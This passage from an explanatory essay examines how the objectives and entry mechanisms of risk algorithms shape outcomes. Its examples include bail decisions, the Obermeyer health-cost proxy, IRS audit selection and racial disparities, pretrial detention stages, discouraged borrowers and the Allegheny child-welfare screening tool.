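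These estimates come from simulations in which every judge always follows the algorithm. They also depend on what the jailed defendants would have done if released. As a worst case, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. The working paper reports a 14.4% reduction in missed hearings under this assumption, but the rate in the same table, 10.49% of defendants, is only about 7.5% below the judges' 11.34%. The algorithm still improves on the judges by either figure.

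### Why they chose bail and not sentencing

When sentencing a convicted person, a judge may consider deterrence, retribution and the person's remorse as well as the risk of reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that nobody measures the first three. An algorithm could predict reoffending better than the judge and still recommend worse sentences. The researchers concluded that evidence about prediction alone could not show that judges sentence badly, but they left open whether risk tools might help with sentencing.

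For bail, the law reduces the judge's task to a forecast, so there are fewer other objectives to consider. A person in jail cannot miss a hearing, so the researchers needed to predict only what people would do if released. They chose bail because they expected its omitted payoffs to be "specific and narrow in scope", and therefore possible to check.

This choice was sensible for an experiment comparing people with algorithms, but it is less reassuring as a guide to what courts should do. A law can require judges to consider only missed hearings, but jail will still affect defendants' families. Kleinberg and colleagues list effects on families among the harms of pretrial jail, along with lost freedom, a higher chance of conviction and lower employment afterwards. In Mitchell and colleagues' wider sense, the law itself may have narrowed the goal too far.

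### Checks on other crimes and race

Judges might have ignored the law and tried to prevent violence as well. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained a separate algorithm on each of several outcomes and measured how using it would affect the other outcomes. The table shows how the results would differ from the judges' if the court used each algorithm and jailed the same number of people as the judges did.

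| Outcome the algorithm predicts | Missed hearings | Any new arrest | New arrest for violent crime | New arrest for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing | −24.7% | −11.1% | −15.0% | −13.3% |
| Any new arrest | −15.0% | −17.7% | −30.9% | −40.9% |
| New arrest for violent crime | −2.5% | −9.1% | −43.2% | −57.2% |
| New arrest for murder, rape or robbery | −3.4% | −8.4% | −42.8% | −57.3% |

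Every entry is a reduction, so the court could pick any of these targets and do better than the judges on all four outcomes. A hidden concern about violence therefore does not explain why the judges did worse. The outcomes are correlated because many of the same people are at high risk of all of them. Among the 1% of released defendants most likely to miss court, 62.7% had a new arrest, compared with about 26% of all released defendants.

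The choice of target still makes a large difference. If a court used the algorithm to predict missed hearings, it would have about 85 missed hearings and 12 new arrests for murder, rape or robbery per 1,000 defendants. If it used the algorithm to predict those serious crimes instead, it would have about 110 missed hearings and 6 such arrests, or roughly four more missed hearings for each arrest prevented. Most people would probably accept that exchange, but New York law directed judges to focus on missed hearings.

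Race was the other omitted payoff that the study could test. Black and Hispanic people made up 82.0% of defendants and 88.9% of those whom judges jailed. The main algorithm would have raised their share of the jail population slightly, to 90.1%, even though race was not an input. Kleinberg and colleagues then limited how many Black and Hispanic defendants the simulated court could detain. Keeping the jail population's racial composition the same as under the judges barely affected the results, and missed hearings were still 24.6% lower. When each group's share of the jail population had to match its share of defendants, the reduction was 23.0%. The court could therefore reduce both missed hearings and racial disparities in jail if someone imposed the limit.

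Doing no worse than the judges is a weak standard for racial equality. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of judges' decisions, meaning that judges released the two groups at different rates even when their risk was the same. Using the stricter standard, that the jail population should have the same racial composition as the defendants, means assuming that the police arrested the right people. Both standards also count only how many people of each race are in jail, so they miss other differences. For example, one jail population could contain far more sole carers than another with the same racial composition.

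### Jobs and families

The data did not include employment or family circumstances, so Kleinberg and colleagues could not test directly whether judges gave weight to them. Judges did have some of this information, because a local non-profit gave them release recommendations based on six questions, including whether the defendant had a job, a school place or another full-time activity.

Comparing the judges and the algorithm at the same jail rate avoids deciding how many missed hearings would justify jailing one more person, but it still treats every detention as equally harmful. The weights from the example of A and B give a rough idea of how much this could matter. The algorithm prevents 28 more missed hearings per 1,000 defendants than the judges, a gain of 280 units. A's detention does 3 units more harm than B's, so the gain would disappear if about 93 of the 264 jail places went to people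 like A instead of people like B. That would be a large shift, which suggests that the algorithm could still do better even if judges gave moderate attention to families. If the harm to children were given more weight, a smaller shift would be enough to cancel the gain.

Kleinberg and colleagues also looked for indirect evidence in an experiment from 1981. Half of the 16 Philadelphia judges in the experiment, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on predicted risk. Across 1,920 cases, these judges followed the guidelines in many more of their decisions than the other judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues reasoned that judges who had already struck the right balance between risk and other concerns would have ignored the guidelines.

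This inference is weaker than it looks, because a judge who cared about children but was bad at estimating risk could welcome a better estimate, use it for most defendants and still release sole carers. Other judges may have complied only because they thought the court expected it. The experiment is better evidence that judges could improve their forecasts than that they had no other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues present it as suggestive and say that more data on jobs and families would be useful.

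Another finding by Kleinberg and colleagues is open to a similar doubt. They trained an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions from the court file, then simulated a court that jailed the people whom judges were most likely to jail. This "predicted judge" prevented more missed hearings than the real judges at the same jail rate. They inferred that what judges notice outside the file, such as a defendant's demeanour, mostly adds noise. But suppose a judge releases A for the sake of the children and jails B. The file does not mention the children, and the decision is worse at preventing missed hearings, so it would also count as noise.

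### Finding mistakes without knowing what the judge wants

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan (2022) showed that, without further assumptions, court records can prove very little about a judge whose preferences are unknown. If every recorded characteristic might affect how bad the judge thinks it is to jail someone, almost any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate forecasts, because the judge may apply a different risk threshold to every kind of defendant. The main exception is when the data show that, among people with identical records, those jailed were less risky than those released.

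Researchers can make progress if they assume that some characteristics matter to the judge only as signs of risk. They also need a limit on how risky the jailed people could have been. Because New York cases reach judges more or less at random, the results of lenient judges provide such a limit. The test then compares defendants who are alike in everything that the judge may care about for its own sake. For each set of such defendants, accurate forecasts require that

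highest missed-hearing rate in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit for any jailed group

Suppose the judge may care about race and age in their own right, but about past missed hearings only because they indicate risk. Among defendants of the same race and age, the judge releases some who have missed several hearings, and half of them miss court again. The judge also jails some with clean records, at most 30% of whom would have missed court if released. No preference about race or age can explain these decisions. By jailing some of the first group and releasing the same number from the second, the judge could have had fewer missed hearings with as many people in jail.

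In a 2024 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Rambachan applied the test to individual New York judges and estimated that at least 20% made systematic mistakes in predicting missed hearings. These judges responded too little to the difference between very low-risk and very high-risk people. The result supports Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that some judges forecast badly, but under weaker assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues had pooled the judges' decisions. According to Rambachan, conclusions from the pooled comparison depend on assuming that preferences do not vary between judges or between defendants, and that all judges have the same kind of private information.

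Which preferences an analyst allows for can affect which judges seem to be making mistakes. Rambachan gives the example of a preference for leniency towards younger defendants, citing Stevenson and Doleac's (2019) study of judges in Virginia. Youth usually raises a risk score. In the New York bail data, a 20-year-old had a predicted risk about 6 percentage points higher than a 40-year-old with a similar record. A judge who is more lenient towards the young may release the 20-year-old first, and an analyst who counts only missed hearings will see this as an error. The analyst can avoid this by comparing defendants of the same age, since age is in the file.

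Family circumstances are harder to allow for. In Rambachan's model, anything the judge sees and the researcher does not can change the judge's forecast but not their preferences. A judge who often releases sole carers for their children's sake could therefore fail the test and be among the 20%.

Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges who failed the test. Using an algorithm only for the very low-risk and very high-risk cases in which they made mistakes was never worse than leaving the decisions to them, and it improved the worst-case estimate of social welfare by up to 20%. Replacing these judges in all their cases reduced welfare by up to 25% for some weightings of jail against missed hearings. But the welfare measure included only jail and missed hearings, so it also treated everyone's detention as equally harmful.

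### When judges overrule a risk tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk tool's recommendation and can override it, whereas the New York judges did not see the researchers' algorithm. For each judge, the study estimated how much misconduct (missed hearings and new arrests) would have occurred if the judge had released the same share of defendants but chosen them by the tool's scores. Holding the release rate fixed kept judges from looking less accurate merely because they were more lenient.

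Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, and nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the tool and were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

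The better judges were also more likely to order counselling or addiction treatment. Some of their success may therefore have come from helping the people they released stay out of trouble, not only from choosing whom to release.

Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they redefined the goal to count only missed hearings, only new arrests or only new violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They also repeated the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and the severity of the charge, in case judges were pursuing objectives that the law does not allow. The judges' poor results are therefore hard to explain as a disagreement about which kind of misconduct matters most. But none of these checks includes the harm that detention does to a defendant's children.

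The researchers would defend leaving out the harm to a defendant's family on the grounds that the law excludes it. Judges in the city may consider a defendant's circumstances only if they are relevant to the risk of misconduct. By that standard, a judge who jails B and releases A because A cares for children has made the wrong decision. The 90% figure is therefore strong evidence about how well judges perform the task the law gives them. If the law also required judges to weigh the harm of jail to a family, researchers would have to measure that harm before they could say whether the same judges did worse than the tool.

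## How much does the chosen objective change who is selected?

In the New York bail simulations, the harms a court prevented depended on the outcome it predicted. The choice of target can also change which people an institution selects. In one tax study, changing the target reversed which racial group the authority would audit more.

People object to a target either because it is a bad proxy, meaning a poor measure of a goal that everyone involved shares, or because they reject the goal, even if the target measures it well. Evidence can show that a proxy is bad, but it cannot settle what the goal should be, as with the college's financial aid.

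### Health costs as a measure of illness

US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and use commercial algorithms to find them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one that affected millions of patients. The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, and health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

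In the study, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. This happened because costs depend on access to care as well as on health. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and his care costs $7,000. An accurate model of costs will rank the first patient higher, although the second may need help more. As with the two defendants, a calibration test could miss the problem, because detecting it requires a separate measure of health.

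Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if the programme treated equally sick patients equally, Black patients' share of those receiving extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. Simply replacing cost with another target might change the share less, because the new target could have similar flaws. For example, a count of diagnoses misses illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor.

If the programme exists to help the sickest patients, cost is a bad proxy, and probably few people would defend it after seeing the comparison. But an insurer might run the same programme to save money, in which case predicted cost would be close to what it wanted. Critics would then have to argue that saving money is the wrong goal for a programme that allocates care.

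The study is seven years old and does not show what hospitals use today. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that the researchers later developed a corrected version with fairer and more accurate predictions.

### Any tax error, or the most unpaid tax

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has used models since the 1970s to help choose whom to audit. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared two targets for such a model. One was whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by at least $200, and the other was the amount. If δ is the understated tax and X is what the IRS knows from the return, the models rank people by

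P(δ ≥ $200 | X) or E(δ | X)

Suppose taxpayer A has a 90% chance of an error averaging $1,000, and taxpayer B has a 40% chance of an error averaging $20,000. A model that predicts whether there is any error ranks A first, while a model that predicts the dollar amount of error ranks B first, because the expected amount is $900 for A and $8,000 for B.

The researchers used about 71,900 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random, which avoided the selective labels problem, and checked almost line by line. They simulated auditing the 0.644% of taxpayers each model ranked highest, about 1.1 million returns a year. Both models below are random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The last row shows what an agency could find if it knew every taxpayer's true debt.

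| Ranking | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits finding no substantial error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of any error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Predicted amount | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| True amount | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

The any-error model selected mostly taxpayers with lower-middle and middle incomes, and none from the highest-earning 20%. When the target was the amount of the error, audit rates rose almost steadily with income, as they would if the IRS knew the true amounts. In the random audits, high earners made errors more often than others, and the top tenth had the largest errors on average. The any-error model didn't select them because its predictions of lower earners' errors were more certain.

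Adding fairness criteria changed who was selected much less than changing the target did. When Black and colleagues trained the any-error model to have equal error rates across income groups, the tax it found fell from $3.05 billion to $0.53 billion, and it still selected fewer of the highest earners than the ranking by true amount did.

For an agency that wants revenue, "any error" is a bad proxy for unpaid tax. But an agency might reasonably put more weight on leaving honest taxpayers alone, because an audit takes time and causes stress. About 39,000 audits a year would find nothing substantial under the any-error model, compared with about 262,000 under the amount model. With the amount model, the IRS would find roughly $32,000 more in unpaid tax for each additional needless audit.

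The researchers also tried a third objective, the most return for each dollar spent on auditing. They replaced the limit on the number of audits with a budget of $125 million, about what they estimated the IRS spent each year. Auditing people in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When the researchers ranked people by predicted amount alone, expensive cases used up the budget and the audits found $2.2 billion. The audits found $21.1 billion when people were ranked by predicted amount divided by cost, but almost all the people selected had low incomes.

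An agency short of money therefore has a financial reason to audit poorer people. But part of the difference in cost comes from the agency's own methods. The IRS audits many low-income people by post and treats a failure to reply as an admission of error. According to an earlier study that Black and colleagues cite, up to 75% of people in one kind of postal audit lost their claim because they did not reply, the letter could not be delivered or their evidence was insufficient. Some of them may have been entitled to the money.

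### Audit rates by race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues asked whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more than others. They used about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The kind of audit in the study concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so if it is larger than the tax a person owes, the government pays out the difference.

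The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name (F), surname (S) and neighbourhood (G). If B means that the person is Black, then

P(B | F, S, G) ∝ P(F | B) × P(S | B) × P(G | B) × P(B)

Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, and a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, their surname three times as common, and an address in their neighbourhood four times as common. Together, these multiply the odds that the taxpayer is Black by 24, which raises the probability from 12% to about 77%. The method assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group, which is unlikely to be strictly true.

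Elzayn and colleagues then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first was a weighted average, in which a return with a 77% probability of coming from a Black taxpayer counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black taxpayer. For the second, they fitted a straight line relating audits to the probability of being Black and compared its values at 0% and 100%. Under certain conditions, the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it, so the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers checked these conditions using about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records in which people had stated their race. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others. The weighted average gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others.

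The gap was largest among people who claimed the EITC. The IRS selected most of these cases automatically, without using race, and its main programme targeted people who had overclaimed refundable credits. The researchers used the random audits to simulate other ways of selecting claimants, auditing about 1.45% of them each time. They examined both overclaimed credits and all unpaid tax, including tax on hidden income.

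| How the IRS selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average unpaid tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

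The two objectives lead to the selection of people who make different mistakes. The claimants who owe most tend to run businesses and hide enough income to appear eligible for the credit, and relatively few of them are Black. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. The researchers estimated that 26.6% of Black claimants' returns contained such an error, compared with 16.3% of other claimants' returns. Family structure probably explains part of the difference. Black Americans have lower marriage rates, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

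The rows based on true amounts let us separate the effect of poor measurement from the effect of the chosen goal. Black claimants' actual audit rate was 1.96 percentage points higher than that of non-Black claimants. If the IRS had still focused on credits but measured overclaims perfectly, the gap would have been 1.08 points. If it had instead targeted total unpaid tax, also perfectly measured, Black claimants' rate would have been 0.89 points lower than that of the others. Changing the goal therefore shifts the gap more than twice as much as improving the measurement. This division is rough, because the IRS keeps the details of its system secret and may not have pursued credit overclaims alone.

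An auditor who wanted equal audit rates would reject both objectives. If the IRS targeted predicted total unpaid tax, it would audit non-Black claimants at almost four times the rate of Black claimants. Someone who thinks the IRS should pursue the largest debts, whoever owes them, would not object.

Overclaimed credits are a bad proxy for unpaid tax. Audits based on predicted overclaims find $5,952 per return, compared with $10,164 for audits based on predicted total unpaid tax. But a politician might think it worse for the government to pay out money wrongly than to fail to collect it. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that 26.5% of spending on refundable credits in 2025, about $28.1 billion, was improper. If the IRS switched to predicted total unpaid tax, the average overclaimed credit on an audited return would fall from $5,144 to $2,174,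 so anyone whose goal was to stop wrongful payments would have good reason to resist the change. Others would answer that the IRS usually freezes a refund during an audit, which is hardest on families who need the money for rent.

The switch would also make each audit more expensive. An audit costs the IRS about $370 if the claimant has a substantial business and $23 otherwise, and the share of audited claimants with such a business would rise from 3% to 93%. These figures imply that the average cost would rise from about $33 to about $345. The change still looks worthwhile financially, because audits would find about $4,200 more unpaid tax on average. But with the same staff, the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants.

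### What the IRS changed

In May 2023, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate that the agency was deeply concerned by the findings. In another letter that September, the IRS (2023) said its own work had broadly confirmed them and that it had begun to change how it selected EITC cases. Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants* reported that the agency also promised far fewer audits by mail of the EITC and three other credits in the next fiscal year.

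Doing fewer audits is a different remedy from changing the objective. If the IRS halved its EITC audits but ranked claimants as before, it might audit 1.50% of Black claimants and 0.52% of others. The gap in percentage points would halve, but the rate for Black claimants would still be almost three times as high.

The IRS tried both remedies, cutting EITC audits and testing two new selection models. The Treasury's tax watchdog, TIGTA, reviewed these efforts in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) and found that the agency had no results yet and still needed to define its process for reducing the racial disparity.

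Audits still fall overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, according to Hood (2026), *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The staff cuts may make it harder to change the objective, since business audits need more time and expertise.

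### How much better construction can repair

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, argue that algorithms in criminal justice usually fail because people build them badly, and that better builders could fix them. They regard algorithmic bias as largely a case of omitted payoff bias, in which the developer leaves out fairness even though society wants it as well as accuracy. A developer can account for fairness by choosing a target that prejudice has distorted less, such as convictions instead of arrests, or by setting different thresholds for different groups. They write that algorithms come with "equity knobs", which a policymaker can adjust more easily than a judge's habits.

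Their main example is a pretrial tool they helped build for New York City, introduced in 2019. The old tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new one recommended it for 83.9% of Black defendants and 83.5% of white defendants. It also passed a calibration test by race. When judges then made their own decisions, a gap of three percentage points in favour of white defendants reappeared.

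This argument works well for bad proxies. The health care algorithm was a construction failure in this sense, and its critics built a better version. Part of the tax disparity is similar. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether claimants are entitled to claim children, and Elzayn and colleagues found that the father's details were missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. They also found signs that changing the data used for prediction could reduce the racial gap with little loss in the overclaimed credit that audits detect, so even someone committed to policing credits should welcome the change.

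The argument is weaker when people dispute the goal. An equity knob lets a policymaker choose a setting, but someone must still decide which setting is right and who may choose it. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that risk thresholds involve value judgements, and say that developers sometimes make these judgements alone. In New York, the city government set the thresholds by asking how many more people courts could release without increasing the rate of missed hearings. People could accept how the model was built and still object to those thresholds. A prosecutor might think the rate of missed hearings was already too high, while a campaigner might think missed hearings were no reason to jail anyone.

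They also recommend designing algorithms around a model of what the decision-maker really wants. This would help a judge whose aims current tools ignore. At the IRS, where the decision-maker wanted to find overclaimed credits, it could produce an excellent detector of them. People who object to that priority would then face a more effective version of the policy they oppose.

A well-built model can still narrow a dispute about goals by showing what is lost by choosing each one. Some people may have supported the focus on credits because they assumed that EITC claimants' largest debts came from wrongly paid credits, and the simulations give them a reason to change their minds. But someone who thinks a wrongly paid credit is worse than the same sum in unpaid business tax can accept all the results and still prefer the old target.

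## Can a model be fair to the people it scores if the route to being scored is unfair?

The IRS can score anyone who files a tax return. A pretrial tool scores only people the police have arrested, and a lending model usually scores only people who have applied for a loan, either on their own initiative or because a lender sent them an offer.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that a fairness test on the people a model scores can miss unfairness in the entry mechanism, the process that determines who gets scored. The police may target a racial minority, for example, or a lender's staff may discourage some people from applying. The model may treat everyone in the file equally well, even though the file includes people who should not be in it and omits others who would have applied.

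### Equal error rates, unequal results

The burden of wrongful detention on a group depends on two probabilities. For people in group a who would not reoffend (Y = 0),

P(wrongly detained) = P(arrested | Y = 0, a) × P(detained | arrested, Y = 0, a)

For someone who should not be flagged, the chance of being flagged is their chance of being scored multiplied by the false positive rate. An auditor can compare false positive rates across groups, but the chance of being scored does not appear in a confusion matrix. Similarly, a creditworthy person's chance of getting a loan is their chance of applying multiplied by their chance of approval if they apply.

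Suppose two groups each include 10,000 people who would not reoffend. The police arrest 2% of these people in group 1 and 6% in group 2. Each group also includes 1,000 creditworthy people who need a loan, and 50% of them apply in group 1 and 30% in group 2. The court and the bank treat the groups equally once people reach them.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who would not reoffend | 10,000 | 10,000 |
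| Arrested | 200 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| **Wrongly detained** | **40** | **120** |
| Creditworthy people who need a loan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Apply | 500 | 300 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 80% |
| **Get a loan** | **400** | **240** |

Both models satisfy their fairness criterion, but the court wrongly detains three times as many people from group 2 as from group 1, and the bank lends to 160 fewer people from group 2. Someone who counted only the bank's mistakes might wrongly conclude that group 2 fared better. The bank refuses 100 creditworthy applicants from group 1 and only 60 from group 2, because 700 creditworthy people in group 2 never applied.

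When a decision imposes a burden, such as detention, people are harmed by being in the population. Even the 480 people in group 2 whom the court releases have been arrested. If the decision instead confers a benefit, such as a loan, the harm comes from being left out. A high rate of entry can therefore be a sign of unfair treatment in the case of detention and of good access in the case of loans.

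Different entry rates are not always unfair. People who would not reoffend may still have committed the offence for which the police arrested them, and one group may have committed more such offences. It would be unfair if the police arrested people in group 2 for conduct they ignored in group 1. The formula gives the size of the difference, but someone still has to find the cause and judge whether it is acceptable.

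### Who reaches a detention hearing

In *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2023) followed defendants through the stages of pretrial detention in one US federal court. They analysed 4,809 cases from 2009 to 2019, all involving US citizens.

At the first hearing, usually within 48 hours of arrest, a federal prosecutor decides whether to ask for a detention hearing. For some charges, including violent offences and serious drug offences, the law entitles the prosecutor to one, and the judge must keep the defendant in custody until it takes place, usually for up to three more business days. In the meantime, pretrial services officers investigate the defendant and recommend release or detention. The prosecutor's choice nearly always decided the outcome of the first hearing. The court held 98% of defendants when the prosecutor asked for detention and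 released 92% when the prosecutor did not.

| | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge entitles the prosecutor to a detention hearing | 43% | 74% | 70% |
| Prosecutor asks for detention | 45% | 73% | 75% |
| Released at the first hearing | 53% | 23% | 25% |
| Released at any time before trial | 73% | 52% | 48% |

White defendants had lower risk scores on average, which accounts for some of these differences. When Grossman and colleagues compared defendants with similar scores, Hispanic defendants were still 13 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released at the first hearing. Among people still in custody after that hearing, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in later release rates. An auditor who looked only at the later decisions could conclude that the court treated the groups alike, even though Hispanic defendants were more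 likely to face those decisions.

Charges explain part of the gap. Hispanic defendants were 15 points more likely than white defendants of similar risk to face a charge that triggered the entitlement. Prosecutors asked for detention 12 points more often for Hispanic defendants, and this difference fell to 7 points when the researchers accounted for the entitlement. A conventional test for discrimination, which compares people alike in every recorded respect, including the exact charge, found a gap of only 3 points. Prosecutors may indeed have rarely treated people differently because of their race. But because the test compares people with the same charge, it leaves out the effect of the entitlement rule, which the researchers found to be only loosely connected to risk.

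The results for Black defendants were less clear. After adjusting for risk, the study found no significant gap in release at the first hearing or overall. Other courts may differ. *When Disparities Compound* (jsystempartners) describes research in San Francisco, Orleans Parish and Pima County, where Black people's odds of pretrial detention were up to 54% higher than those of people in similar situations.

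Risk scores also leave out some information that prosecutors and judges may have, such as gang membership, although Grossman and colleagues found similar results with several scores. Their data begin after the arrest and the charge, which is a bigger limitation here because the data show how people reach a detention hearing but not whether the police should have arrested them. Charging seems to matter elsewhere too. MDRC's *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pretrial Processes* reports that, in one place where researchers could follow the whole process, disparities built up from one decision to the next, and those that arose at charging contributed to longer sentences.

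### People who need credit and do not apply

Researchers use the term "discouraged borrowers" for people who need credit but do not apply because they expect to be refused. In the New York Fed's February 2025 survey, 8.5% of respondents were discouraged borrowers, the highest share since the survey began in 2013 (Fortune, 2025). Some of them were probably right that a lender would turn them down. Rostamkalaei, Riding and Saridakis use a narrower definition that includes only creditworthy people, which more closely fits the 700 people in group 2 who never applied. They are difficult to count because banks have no files on people who do not apply.

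The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) found that Black and Hispanic adults applied for credit at rates similar to those of white and Asian adults. But 54% of Black applicants received less credit than they requested or none at all, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Differences in income and age did not fully explain the gap.

If one group needs credit more than another, equal application rates could still mean that a smaller share of its members in need apply. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of the other need a loan, only people who need a loan apply, and 33% of each group applies. Then about 83% of those in need apply in the first group and 55% in the second. The survey gives some reason to suspect such a difference. In 2025, 15% of Black adults and 4% of white adults used payday loans or similar products, which are usually expensive.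 The Federal Reserve says that people who doubt a bank would approve them may turn to these products. But others may have used them after a bank refused them, so the figures can't show how many creditworthy people never applied.

The evidence on marketing is weaker still. NEFE's *How Race, Income Play a Role in Discriminatory Practices* (2022) describes a poll in which 36% of LGBTQIA+ respondents said they felt blocked or discouraged by how financial services were designed, marketed or offered. This is a reason to look at lenders' marketing, but people can feel discouraged without receiving fewer offers. Overall, the case for unequal entry is stronger for the federal court than for lending, where the best recent survey finds most of the visible inequality among people who did apply.

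### Whose lives are in the county's records

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a family enters the child-welfare system when someone reports a concern about a child. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse. For most other reports, which mainly concern neglect, call screeners decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. More exactly, the model predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within that time.

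According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2017), people reported concerns about 168 of every 1,000 Black children and 48 of every 1,000 white children in 2015.

The tool seems to have reduced racial gaps in the decisions the county makes after receiving a report. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that did not require an automatic investigation. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by about 3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals from home. Two of the paper's three authors helped develop the AFST. However, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening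 Tool* (2023), which the county commissioned from other researchers, also found smaller racial differences after the tool and related policy changes were introduced.

Even a tool that closed the gap between the rates at which the county investigates reports would leave most of the inequality in place. If the county investigated 50% of reports about Black children and 39% of those about white children, it would investigate about 84 of every 1,000 Black children and 19 of every 1,000 white children. At an equal rate of 44%, the numbers would be 74 and 21. Black children would still be 3.5 times as likely as white children to face an investigation, down from about 4.5 times. These figures are rough, because the reporting rates include allegations of abuse.

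The unequal reporting may have several causes. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite older studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse in Black children and to miss it in white children. They also cite evidence that poverty increases the risk of maltreatment, and that accounting for income reduces the racial gaps and sometimes reverses them. Reports prompted by real danger are not an unfair route to being scored, though the poverty behind them may be unjust.

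Child protection can also be both a burden and a benefit. An investigation can frighten a family and end in a child's removal, but it can rescue a child or bring a parent help. The same bias in reporting can harm a Black family that a doctor reports without good reason, by bringing it into the population, and a white child whose injuries a doctor overlooks, by leaving the child out.

A family's score can also depend on what the county has on record about it. The AFST uses data from public services, including jails, juvenile probation, public benefits and publicly funded mental health care. Two mothers might have the same depression and face the same complaint, but one sees a private therapist while the other attends a public clinic. The model may count the treatment at the clinic, but it probably has no record of the private therapy.

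ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* examined county data on reports from 2010 to 2014 and the version of the tool in use in 2021. It found that 97% of reported households with a Black member, and 80% of other reported households, had at least one marker for past eligibility for public benefits. A family could have a marker without ever having used the benefit. Among children whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a public mental health record, those linked to such a record scored up to 3 points higher on the 20-point scale. Harvard Law School's *Algorithms and their unintended consequences for the poor* reports that poor and working-class families in the county told Virginia Eubanks in interviews that they feared the system would wrongly flag them because they used public services.

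The department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) states that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, so more records do not always mean a higher score. But a family with almost no records gets no score, as happened with about 10% of reports in April 2017. Under the first version of the tool, the county investigated 23% of reports without a score, 31% of those with low scores and 41% of reports overall. The lower rate may be because the reports without scores were less serious. Still, families without scores are missing from any test that compares scores across groups, and families who can pay for private services are probably more likely to be among them.

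### Is a court or bank responsible only for its own stage?

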